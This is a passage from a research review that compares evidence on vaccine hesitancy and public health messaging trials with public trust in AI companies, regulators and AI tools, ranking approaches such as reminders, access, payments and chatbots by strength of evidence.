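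Curiosity predicted refusal much less than trust did. People who enjoy hard thinking refused the vaccine about as often as people who don't. Participants who asked to read more of the researchers' fact-checks of claims about the war in Ukraine were only slightly less likely to refuse it. This fits Goldenberg's view that distrust matters more than ignorance, although interest in Ukraine is a weak measure of what people know about vaccines.

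No single predictor held in every country. Conspiracy thinking was strongly linked to refusal in Greece, Poland and Romania, but had little or no link in Belgium, Brazil, Denmark and Italy. Trust in government predicted vaccination in most countries. Zilinsky and Theocharis point out that Brazil's president spread doubts about the vaccines, so Brazilians who trusted him had a reason to hesitate. Trust makes people more likely to follow advice, whatever the advice is. If a government warned parents about chatbots, the parents who trusted it most would presumably be the most likely to remove them from their children's phones.

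### Trust in science and in health services

Trust in science also goes with confidence in vaccines in most of the world, and the views of other people in the country seem to matter. *Trust in science, social consensus and vaccine confidence* (2021), by Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson, used a 2018 survey of more than 120,000 people in 126 countries. People were more confident in vaccines if they lived in a country where trust in science was high, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own trust. A person's own trust in science was also more strongly linked to confidence in vaccines in countries where people broadly agreed that science is trustworthy. One plausible reason is that people notice what their neighbours and colleagues take for granted.

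Trust in science can't guide people on AI in the same way, because AI researchers disagree so much among themselves.

Even for vaccines, more trust doesn't always go with less hesitancy. Huang, Wu and Li (2025), in *Why did people refuse vaccination during the pandemic?*, surveyed 3,000 Chinese adults in mid-2021. Those who trusted the healthcare system were less hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, but those who trusted science or the media were more hesitant. The researchers suggest that people who trust science may read more about a vaccine and examine claims about it more critically.

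There may also be a statistical explanation. Trust in science and trust in the health system usually go together, so after a model controls for trust in the health system, the remaining variation in trust in science may mostly reflect people who trust scientists more than they trust the health system. Such people in China had reason to be cautious, because in 2018 one of the country's largest vaccine makers turned out to have supplied more than 250,000 substandard doses of whooping cough vaccine for children.

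Many university AI experts distrust AI companies but not computer science. Asking them only whether they trust "science" or "experts" would miss their main concern.

In *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024) tested what makes people trust a particular scientist. They asked 8,441 people in ten countries to rate made-up research findings, and randomly varied the details of the research and the scientist. The researchers had expected public activism to reduce trust in scientists, but participants found activist scientists more trustworthy. Whether the scientist came from the participant's own country made no difference.

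In the same study, people's political views were strongly linked to trust in science in democracies but had little link to it in autocracies. This matters for AI because most of the detailed polling on AI regulators comes from the United States, where confidence in those regulators has recently changed along party lines.

### Confidence in AI regulation changed with the president

In 2024, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that this had risen to 67% by February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times. There were large changes within each party that these national figures don't show.

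| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the first survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, during the second. Both times, the president's party had more confidence in the government to regulate AI, by 16 points in 2024 and 13 points in 2026.

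Many people therefore seem to answer a question about AI regulation partly as a question about the president, but party explains only some of the distrust. Most people in the president's own party also lacked confidence (54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump). In the opposing party, the share was 70% of Republicans under Biden and 74% of Democrats under Trump. So confidence fell a little from Biden to Trump, both in the president's party and in the opposing party.

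Some of the change may be a response to policy instead of party loyalty. A Democrat who wants strict rules for AI companies could reasonably have more confidence in an administration that promises them. Surveys could test this explanation by asking about an agency that kept the same leaders and rules under both presidents. If the partisan gap in confidence in that agency also reversed, policy would be a poor explanation. The question also doesn't measure why people lack confidence. Some may expect the government to allow dangerous AI products, while others may expect it to block useful ones.

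Confidence in companies also split by party, even though elections don't change who runs them. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers in 2024, but by 2026 they were 12 points apart. Democrats may have come to see the big AI companies as allies of the administration, or the parties may have come to differ about AI itself, which then affected their confidence in the companies.

If the public sees an AI oversight body as an arm of the White House, about three-quarters of the opposing party may distrust it from the start, and the distrust may shift to the other party after the next change of president. A vaccine regulator can have the same problem, but an AI regulator is more exposed because it is newer and has less of a record for people to judge. That is a practical reason to keep an AI regulator at some distance from the president.

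### Disliked companies, popular products

British attitudes to AI companies are similarly poor. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* describes tobacco and gambling firms as far more unpopular. Yet half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

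If three in five people dislike AI companies and half use AI weekly, at least a tenth must do both, and the real share is probably much larger. Disliking a company isn't quite the same as distrusting it, since someone might resent its owners' wealth and still believe its product works. But the overlap is a reason not to assume that people who dislike AI companies will refuse to use AI.

People can judge how well a chatbot works more easily than how well a vaccine works. A parent whose child stays healthy all winter can't tell whether the vaccine was the reason, so she has to rely on the people who tested it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can taste the result, and after a few good dinners, the company's reputation may hardly matter to her. But she still can't check where the company keeps her conversations or who reads them.

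Institutional trust should therefore affect what people tell an AI system more than whether they use one. In Britain, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey by the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found falling trust in organisations to keep personal data safe, especially social media and big technology companies. Pew's survey of non-users suggests that worry about data safety keeps some people away from chatbots altogether. Others may use a chatbot for recipes but never mention their health or their debts.

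People also have to rely on institutions when an AI system makes a decision about them. A man whose bank uses AI to assess his loan application can't try the system for several weeks and form his own opinion of it. His trust in the bank and its regulator may matter about as much as a parent's trust in a vaccine regulator. But polls about chatbots provide little evidence about people in his position.

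### Do laws and safeguards make people trust AI?

The largest international study of the question is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm whose work includes advising businesses on AI. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Jersey Finance's summary, *Global Study*, reports that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

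The study also includes a statistical model of what drives trust and acceptance. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Melbourne team's earlier survey of 17 countries, sorted the predictors into four groups. The institutional group covered whether people think current laws and safeguards are adequate and whether they have confidence in the organisations that develop, use and govern AI. The other three were the benefits people expect, the risks they fear, and how well they understand AI. The institutional group had the strongest link with trust, followed by expected benefits.

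This suggests that better laws would make people trust AI more, and there is plenty of room for improvement, since only 43% of people in the 2025 survey thought current regulation was adequate. But the model measures people's opinion of the laws, which may partly result from their trust in AI. Even people who have read none of the laws will naturally call them adequate if they think AI is harmless and inadequate if they think it is dangerous. And if better laws do increase trust, a new law can only have this effect on people who hear about it.

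The case for education has a similar weakness. Jersey Finance's summary connects low trust with low AI literacy and notes that only 39% of people report any AI training. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that about half feel they don't understand AI, or when and how it is used. But people who already like AI are more likely to sign up for a course on it, so they might have trusted it more even without the training.

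### Features that go with trust in government

The most detailed evidence on what people want from public institutions is about government in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 member countries in 2025. On average, 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low trust or none. The United States didn't take part, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports a separate American poll that asked the same question, in which 27% said they trusted the federal government.

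The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) divides what people look for into competence (reliability and responsiveness) and values (openness, integrity and fairness). The table shows how many people rated their government well on some of the questions.

| What people judged | Good mark |
|---|---|
| Administrative services, such as applying for an ID or benefits (recent users only) | 68% |
| Whether the government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately | 42% |
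| Whether its decisions draw on the best available evidence | 42% |
| Whether it can work with businesses and unions on long-term problems | 37% |
| Whether it would refuse a company that wanted a policy harmful to society | 32% |
| Whether people like them have a say in what it does | 31% |

Governments did best on everyday services, but these are only weakly linked to trust in the national government. Opinions about how it makes big, complicated decisions are linked to that trust much more strongly. People were especially likely to trust their government if they thought it used good evidence and balanced the needs of current and future generations. Everyday services matter much more for trust in local government and the civil service.

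People would probably judge an AI regulator the way they judge a national government, because hardly anyone will ever deal with it directly. Most people will hear of it only when it approves a controversial system or fails to stop a harmful one. If so, showing people the evidence behind its rulings would do more for its reputation than a friendly helpline.

In countries where trust in government changed noticeably between 2023 and 2025, changes in how reliable and responsive people found their government explained more of the shift than changes in how fair, honest and open they found it. Integrity also matters. Among people who named corruption as one of their country's three biggest problems, only 28% trusted the government, compared with 54% of those who named the environment. An AI regulator may therefore struggle to keep the public's trust if it is open about its methods but keeps missing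 dangerous products, or if it is skilled but seems too close to the companies it inspects.

The OECD's *Trust steadies, but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust in government was 47 percentage points higher among people who felt the political system gave them a say than among those who didn't. But supporters of the party in power are more likely both to feel heard and to trust the government, so some of that gap may just reflect which party people support. Researchers could better test whether having a say increases trust by inviting randomly selected residents to help decide how their town uses AI, then comparing their trust in the town council with that of residents who weren't invited.

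More than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would protect privacy, ensure fairness and keep humans in effective control. Many people evidently see benefits in government use of AI without trusting the government to run it properly.

Trust can also lag behind performance. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the government fell to 7% in 2012, during its economic crisis. Unemployment has since fallen to 8.5%, and the OECD praises the country's progress on public services and corruption, yet trust fell again between 2023 and 2025. The OECD develops its survey with the governments it studies, so its praise may be somewhat generous. Still, the Greek case suggests an AI regulator could do good work for years before the public gave it much credit.

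### Attitudes to AI may shape trust in its overseers

All these surveys leave open whether people avoid AI because they distrust the companies behind it or distrust the companies because they already dislike AI. An illustrator who loses half her commissions to an image generator will probably think less of the company that made it and the government that allowed it. A shopkeeper who saves an hour a day with a chatbot may become more forgiving of both.

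TUN's *Feeling Connected Boosts Trust in AI, Global Study Finds* describes an international study, led by researchers at Tampere University in Finland, that fits this second account. The best predictors of trust in AI systems and in the companies that build them were a positive attitude to AI and a sense of connection with others when using technology. The Melbourne team treats confidence in companies as a cause of trust in AI, while the Tampere result suggests it may be more an effect of liking AI. Both explanations could be partly right, and a single survey can't separate them.

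The same doubt applies to vaccines. By the time of the 19-country survey, some governments and employers had already required COVID-19 vaccination, provoking protests and lawsuits. A nurse who lost her job for refusing the vaccine would have had a new reason to distrust the government, and her refusal would have caused that distrust.

The change of president offers a rough test of whether confidence in the government affects people's use of AI or the reverse, because it shifted that confidence for reasons that mostly had nothing to do with the technology. If confidence affects use, Democrats should have become more reluctant to use AI since 2024 and Republicans less. Opinions of AI in the two parties seem to have moved in roughly that direction, but people may have adopted their party's position on AI as well as on the government.

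Behaviour would be more convincing evidence. Americans' use of chatbots grew quickly while their confidence in the government to regulate AI fell, so distrust didn't stop the growth, though it may have slowed it. Pew draws its participants from a standing panel, so it should be possible to compare the same people's answers before and after the election. If the Democrats who lost the most confidence took up chatbots as fast as everyone else, distrust of the regulator probably has little effect on whether people use chatbots. It could still affect whether people accept an AI system that makes decisions about them, or whether they turn up to oppose a data centre.

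## Trials of vaccine messages: what raised uptake and what backfired

Randomised trials can show whether a message caused a change, which is difficult to establish from surveys. Researchers can measure people's beliefs and intentions after a message and record whether they get vaccinated, and these results often differ. In *Can financial incentives and other nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations among the vaccine hesitant?*, Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied 2,701 unvaccinated members of a Californian health plan for people on low incomes. Public health messages made them more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it.

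An AI company or regulator that borrows a message from vaccine research should therefore check which outcome it changed.

### Correcting a false belief

The most famous trial in the field seems to show that correcting a myth can do harm. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to five groups. One group read evidence that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. A second read about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, a third read a mother's story of her baby's hospital stay with measles, and a fourth saw photographs of sick children. The control group read about the pros and cons of feeding birds. None of the four messages made parents more willing to give a future child the MMR vaccine.

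Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, then tested a correction of a different myth, that the flu vaccine can give you flu. Of the 1,000 American adults in the study, 43% believed it. The table shows the effects of the two corrections.

| Trial and group | Outcome | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR, third of parents with the least favourable attitudes | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | 8.9% | 5.1% |
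| The same parents | Very likely to give a future child the vaccine | 70% | 45% |
| Flu, adults very worried about side effects | Believe the vaccine can give you flu | 70% | 51% |
| The same adults | Likely to get the vaccine | 46% | 27% |
| Flu, less worried adults | Believe the vaccine can give you flu | 39% | 27% |
| The same adults | Likely to get the vaccine | No clear change | No clear change |

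Each correction weakened the false belief it targeted. But the people most doubtful about the vaccine also became less willing to vaccinate, by 25 percentage points for MMR and 19 for flu. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that people who lost one argument against the vaccine thought of others.

Trying to frighten parents also backfired. The mother's story raised the share of the least favourable group who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%, perhaps because it made them think of children being harmed. The photographs raised the share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. *Nudging toward vaccination*, a review of trials and other studies, describes an American study in which similar pictures seemed to improve parents' views of vaccines, but that study didn't assign parents at random.

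The parents whose intentions fell were ambivalent about vaccines rather than firmly opposed. They averaged 3.0, the midpoint, on a five-point scale of attitudes to vaccines, and 70% of those who read about birds were very likely to vaccinate. The groups were also small. About a quarter of the flu sample was very worried about side effects, or roughly 80 people in each of the three groups. With two groups of 80, a gap of 19 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true drop could have been anywhere from about 4 to 34 points.

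Later studies suggested that the backfire effect is rare. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the flu experiment and did not find the drop in intention to vaccinate. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that strengthened the false belief it was meant to weaken.

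Wood and Porter tested whether corrections made people believe a myth more, so their work doesn't quite refute the two vaccine trials, though people often cite it that way. In both trials, corrections reduced belief in the myth, and the unexpected result was in people's intentions to vaccinate. Haglin's failed replication is more direct evidence against that result, though it only concerns flu. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, an expert's statistics on the safety and effectiveness of the MMR vaccine strengthened pro-vaccine views, while a story about a child who suffered a side effect had almost no detectable effect when people saw it alone.

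So fear of backfire is a poor reason to leave a myth uncorrected. A correction is more likely to fail by changing the belief and nothing else. Nyhan and Reifler point out that refuting myths one by one won't help much if the myths express a general dislike of vaccines instead of causing it. A hospital might convince every patient that its AI note-taker doesn't sell their recordings and still get as many refusals as before.

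### Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers urged health authorities to disclose everything they knew about the vaccines, including the bad news. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested this advice in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. They compared vague reassurance with open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features. Describing the bad features openly made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

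Disclosing a vaccine's side effects can lower its uptake but may make people more willing to take the next one. Suppose a ministry knows that a vaccine often causes two days of fever. If it says so, some people will stay away this winter. If it keeps quiet, some of them will get the vaccine and spend two days in bed, and when the ministry recommends a booster, they will remember that nobody warned them. Aarhus University, where Petersen works, quotes the argument for disclosure: "Openness ensures long-term trust". That is a reasonable forecast, but the experiments measured trust on the day, not years later.

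A smaller trial tested what happens when the bad news comes out anyway. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Some saw a version that sounded certain, and others saw one that included the uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated both fell more among people who had seen the certain version. The difference in intention was about a third of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person from the certain group would have lost more intention than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

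Candour doesn't always reduce acceptance, either. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes an experiment with 2,097 British participants, in which giving people detailed facts, including clinical trial results, made no clear difference to their vaccination intentions or their worry about side effects. In another British trial, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises, researchers rewrote a persuasive message as a balanced account of the evidence. Readers trusted the balanced version as much as the original, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more.

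These results fit together if the effect of openness on uptake depends on what is disclosed. Publishing good or middling facts about a vaccine would do little to reduce uptake, while disclosing a serious drawback would reduce it more, even though that is when people most need the information.

Hesitant people often blame poor communication for their doubts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, and almost 35% said that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 91% said the communication was incomprehensible, and about 61% said it left out key information. But people aren't very reliable judges of what shapes their opinions. When participants ranked sample messages, they found one that gave the benefits and harms in full no more trustworthy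 than one that gave only a flattering figure for the benefits.

None of these studies recorded who got vaccinated, so the case for openness rests on trust and ethics. The case is stronger for AI than for vaccines, because lower acceptance of an AI system isn't always harmful. If a regulator publishes the error rate of a program that screens benefit claims, and people then object to having it judge their claims, they may be right. An oversight body can accept that outcome more easily than a company trying to sell the program.

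### Telling people what doctors believe

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. When they asked 2,101 members of the public to guess that percentage, nine in ten people guessed too low, and the most common guess was 50%.

The researchers told a random part of the public sample the true figure, then followed everyone's vaccination status for nine months. People who had learned what doctors thought were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the gap lasted. This is an unusually good result for a message that takes a few seconds to read. But this was one trial in one country, run when the vaccine was new and people were still deciding whether to get it.

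The message worked because it was true, surprising, and about people the public already trusted on the subject. A campaign for AI would have trouble meeting all three conditions, because AI experts are much more divided and many distrust the AI companies.

Most experts worry more about too little regulation of AI than too much, so an oversight body might find a real consensus to publish, but it would support oversight, not the use of AI. A message about one product could also work some day. If nine in ten radiologists trusted a particular program to find tumours, and patients guessed that five in ten did, the Czech method would apply almost unchanged.

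### What the doctor says in the room

The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers, but many parents put off the vaccine because their children seem too young to need it. A doctor can bring up a vaccine by announcing it ("Your son is due for his HPV vaccine today"), which researchers call a presumptive recommendation, or by asking what the parents think.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Announcements Versus Conversations to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage*, randomly assigned American clinics to train their staff in announcements, in conversations, or in neither. Six months later, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started the vaccine had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in clinics trained to announce than in untrained ones. Training in conversation made no clear difference. The announcement probably works partly because it makes vaccination the normal thing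 to do, and partly because objecting takes some effort.

In motivational interviewing, the doctor asks open questions, reflects back what the person says and tries to draw out their own reasons for change instead of supplying hers. She might ask a hesitant father what would worry him most about measles and then, with his permission, offer facts. Counsellors also use the method to help people drink less or give up smoking.

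It is uncertain whether motivational methods raise vaccination. Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy*, expected them to beat ordinary education but found no sign that they did. Across 55 randomised trials, education made people 10% more likely to get vaccinated than usual care did, which would turn an uptake of 50% into 55%. Motivational methods made them 7% more likely, but only four trials had tested these methods, and the results were compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 45% rise. The studies were also poor, and researchers often didn't check whether the doctor or nurse had used the method.

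*Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 237 trials, found more favourable results. Adding motivational interviewing to a programme raised uptake, clearly so among adults but not among adolescents. Labbé and colleagues left out programmes that combined several methods, whereas Davies and colleagues set out to separate the effects of the methods in such programmes. Motivational interviewing may therefore work better as part of a larger programme than alone, though that is a guess.

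Balanced information can also work better when combined with face-to-face support. *Randomised cluster trial to support informed parental decision-making for the MMR vaccine* (Jackson, Cheater and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial with 142 British parents that combined balanced information with a group discussion and a coaching exercise. Torracinta and colleagues describe a British comparison of this kind, in which significantly more parents reported vaccinating their child after a leaflet and face-to-face support than after the leaflet alone. The aim was to help parents reach an informed decision rather than to push them towards the vaccine, which makes this an attractive model for communicating with the public about AI.

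### Chatbots as vaccine advisers

If conversations work, a chatbot could hold millions of them at very little cost. Early results were encouraging. *Vaccine communication* reports that people rated vaccine messages written by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, above messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But ratings are even less direct evidence of uptake than stated intentions are.

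The best result so far comes from a trial in China, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes. Parents in half the classes could ask a vaccine chatbot questions for two weeks, while the rest received only the existing local promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15.

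| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked in | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Daughter actually vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Parent highly confident in the vaccine | 66.5% | 60.3% |

Willingness and confidence were slightly higher with the chatbot, but they had been before the trial too, and neither changed significantly more in one group than in the other. Behaviour did change. About seven in ten parents were willing all along, but only about 7% of the girls in the original classes had been vaccinated or booked in. Most families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose. The chatbot seems to have prompted willing parents to act, often by ringing a doctor. It appears to have worked more by reminding parents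 and answering their questions than by persuading them.

A gain of 5.3 percentage points is large for two weeks, but most of it is appointments that families may not have kept. Parents in the other classes received nothing new, so a good leaflet might have done as well.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, compared chatbot conversations with a government leaflet. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure. On average, these parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. One group spent at least three minutes with the leaflet. Two other groups spent at least three minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had been given each parent's main reason for holding back and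 instructed to encourage vaccination. The chatbot wrote at length for one of these groups and kept to three sentences at a time for the other. A fourth group saw nothing.

| Gain in intention over no message (points out of 100) | Straight after | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.0 |

The leaflet did at least as well as the chatbots, which tailored every answer. After 45 days, only the leaflet had a statistically significant effect, and Sehgal and colleagues conclude that its effect was more durable. That slightly overstates the result, because the usual chatbot narrowly missed significance and the gap of about two points between it and the leaflet could easily be due to chance. Parents also abandoned the chatbots more often. Between 33 and 39 parents in each chatbot group started the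 session but never gave a final answer, compared with nine in the leaflet group.

No message had a clear effect on whether children got vaccinated within 45 days, but the trial was too small to say much about that. For the usual chatbot, the results were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds. The leaflet's success with such reluctant parents is more evidence that messages rarely backfire. The researchers found no significant differences in how parents responded based on their initial beliefs or background.

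Time spent with the chatbot may partly explain why results differ between chatbot trials. Sehgal and colleagues cite an American experiment in which a chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and answered the final questions in the same sitting. In China, parents could return to the chatbot for two weeks, but most logged in only once or twice, and the typical session lasted about three minutes.

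A third trial tested whether a chatbot could do motivational interviewing. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused COVID-19 vaccines or had accepted them only because of a mandate. Half of them worked through an hour-long lesson each week for five weeks and discussed it with the chatbot, Auricle. The others received links to government websites.

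The assistant had no significant effect on hesitancy, the main outcome, but it raised readiness to get vaccinated (4.5 out of 10, against 3.1 in the other group) and trust in the government's vaccine information (56 out of 100, against 44). Neither difference was still significant three months later. One of the five lessons was about the government's efforts during the pandemic, so the rise in trust may have come more from that lesson than from the interviewing. The researchers also removed a large share of extreme values before the analysis, which makes the results of this small trial harder to rely on.

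Participants' comments suggest why the chatbot didn't do more. Some saw no need for another dose once the worst of the pandemic had passed, and empathy could not change that. One complained that the chatbot seemed stuck in an infinite loop. Chatbots have improved a great deal since this trial began in 2022, and since GPT-4o, so the modest results may understate what current models could do. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT gave evidence-based answers and, when a tester asked for arguments to justify refusing the vaccine, offered to help prepare questions for the paediatrician instead. The advice was good, but the test didn't measure whether anyone followed it.

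Unlike a chatbot that recommends a vaccine, one that recommends an AI note-taker is promoting the same kind of technology as itself. Patients may reasonably wonder whether it is impartial, as they would if a drug company's representative offered to talk through their doubts about the drug.

### Reminders, easier access and money

Brewer and colleagues found that the most reliable ways to raise uptake mostly don't try to change people's opinions. Davies and colleagues estimated how much each component adds to an otherwise identical programme. They measured this in odds, the share of people vaccinated divided by the share not vaccinated. At an uptake of 20%, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A typical education programme multiplies them by 1.33, to about 0.33, or an uptake of 25%. If the programme also offers more chances to get vaccinated, that multiplies the odds by a further 1.49, to about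 0.5, or an uptake of 33%.

The table applies the same sum to other ingredients.

| Added to an education programme | Multiplies the odds by (95% credible interval) | Uptake, from a start of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 25% |
| Help with booking an appointment | 1.24 (1.01–1.52) | 29% |
| A financial incentive | 1.26 (1.06–1.50) | 30% |
| Contact with a person, not an automated tool | 1.31 (1.06–1.63) | 30% |
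| Covering people's costs | 1.47 (1.12–1.94) | 33% |
| More chances to get vaccinated | 1.49 (1.26–1.77) | 33% |
| Motivational interviewing | 1.57 (1.10–2.26) | 34% |

Motivational interviewing, last in the table, has the largest estimate but also the widest interval. When Davies and colleagues left out the American trials, which made up two-thirds of the total, the only ingredients that still had clear effects were covering costs and offering more chances. Their method also assumes that each ingredient adds the same amount whatever else the programme includes, which may not be true.

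Age mattered a good deal. Adults responded better to a person than to an automated tool, while adolescents, if anything, responded better to the tool. Decision aids, which set out the options and their consequences, raised uptake of children's vaccines but apparently lowered uptake of adolescents' vaccines. The reason for this difference is not obvious, and some of these estimates come from only a few trials.

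The evidence on reminders is mixed. Davies and colleagues found no clear effect in any age group, although they found some evidence of a benefit among underserved groups such as poor and minority communities. Two very large trials found that reminders work. In one, *A megastudy of text-based nudges* (2021), Milkman, Patel and colleagues sent 19 sets of text messages to patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. Among 47,306 patients, the texts raised flu vaccination by about two percentage points on average, from 42%. The most effective set reminded patients twice that a flu vaccine was reserved for them.

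*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with customers of the American supermarket chain Walmart. The messages again raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and the best ones told people that a vaccine was waiting for them.

The small size of the effect explains most of the puzzle. A rise of two points from about 29% multiplies the odds by only 1.10, which is too little for an analysis of many varied trials to detect reliably. A single trial can miss it too. In one British trial listed in *A Rapid Systematic Review of Public Responses to Health Messages Encouraging Vaccination*, 52.4% of patients got a flu vaccine at surgeries that sent texts, compared with 50.7% at the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is close to what the megastudies would predict.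 A two-point rise is still worthwhile when texts cost almost nothing and a health service can send a million of them.

Small payments raised vaccine uptake in one trial but not in another. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, offered Swedes 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated. In a trial with 8,286 people, uptake rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%. In California, Jacobson and colleagues offered $10 or $50 and found no increase. The Swedes had only just become eligible and many presumably meant to get vaccinated anyway, while the Californians had gone months without getting the free vaccine. A small payment can get people to do something sooner if they are putting it off, but it doesn't seem to change the minds of people who object.

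Members of the public who advised Davies and colleagues also worried that paying people might increase distrust in the long run. For example, a patient offered $50 to accept an AI note-taker could reasonably suspect that something is wrong with it.

### The approaches ranked, and what each needs

The ranking below goes by how strong the evidence is that an approach raises actual vaccination, not by the size of the effect.

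| Rank | Approach | Evidence on uptake | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easier access and lower costs | Many trials, with clear effects inside and outside the United States | People who are willing already |
| 2 | Text reminders | Very large trials, small effect | A dose that is due and a place to get it |
| 3 | Education | Many trials, modest effect, poor studies | Settled facts to teach |
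| 4 | Payments | Positive on average, but no effect in some hesitant groups | People who are putting it off |
| 5 | Presumptive recommendation | A good trial in clinics | A trusted doctor and one decision at one appointment |
| 6 | Doctors' consensus | One good trial | Experts who agree |
| 7 | Motivational interviewing | Reviews disagree | A trained person with time to talk |
| 8 | Chatbots | More bookings than usual care, no proven gain over a leaflet | Willing people with questions |
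| 9 | Corrections and openness | Little or none; the main trials measured beliefs, trust and intentions | A source people will listen to |

Several of these depend on vaccination being a single act that takes a minute and can't be undone. A text or an announcement only has to persuade someone once. Using a chatbot is a habit, so a message that gets a retired teacher to open one on Monday has failed if she never opens it again. The AI note-taker falls in between, since a patient says yes or no at one appointment but can change her mind at the next.

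It is harder to find an equivalent of the family doctor for AI systems. At the clinic, she could announce an AI note-taker as she announces a vaccine, and more patients would probably accept it. But she isn't an expert on the software, and she has more of a personal stake in recommending it than in giving advice about measles, because it saves her an evening of typing. Outside the clinic, the nearest equivalent may be a colleague or a teenage grandson.

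Easier access and reminders work without a trusted expert, so they should transfer most easily to AI. An oversight body could also use them to help people choose rather than to raise uptake. For example, a hospital could text patients two days before an appointment that the doctor may use an AI note-taker and that they can reply NO to decline. If patients respond as they did in the vaccine trials, a few more would decline, most of whom already wanted to.

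Reminders don't apply to residents fighting a data centre, and those residents may see a payment to each household as a bribe. Openness is the only approach on the list that a developer could adopt unchanged. The Danish and American experiments suggest that by doing so it would gain some trust but lose some support.

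## Experiments on messages about AI

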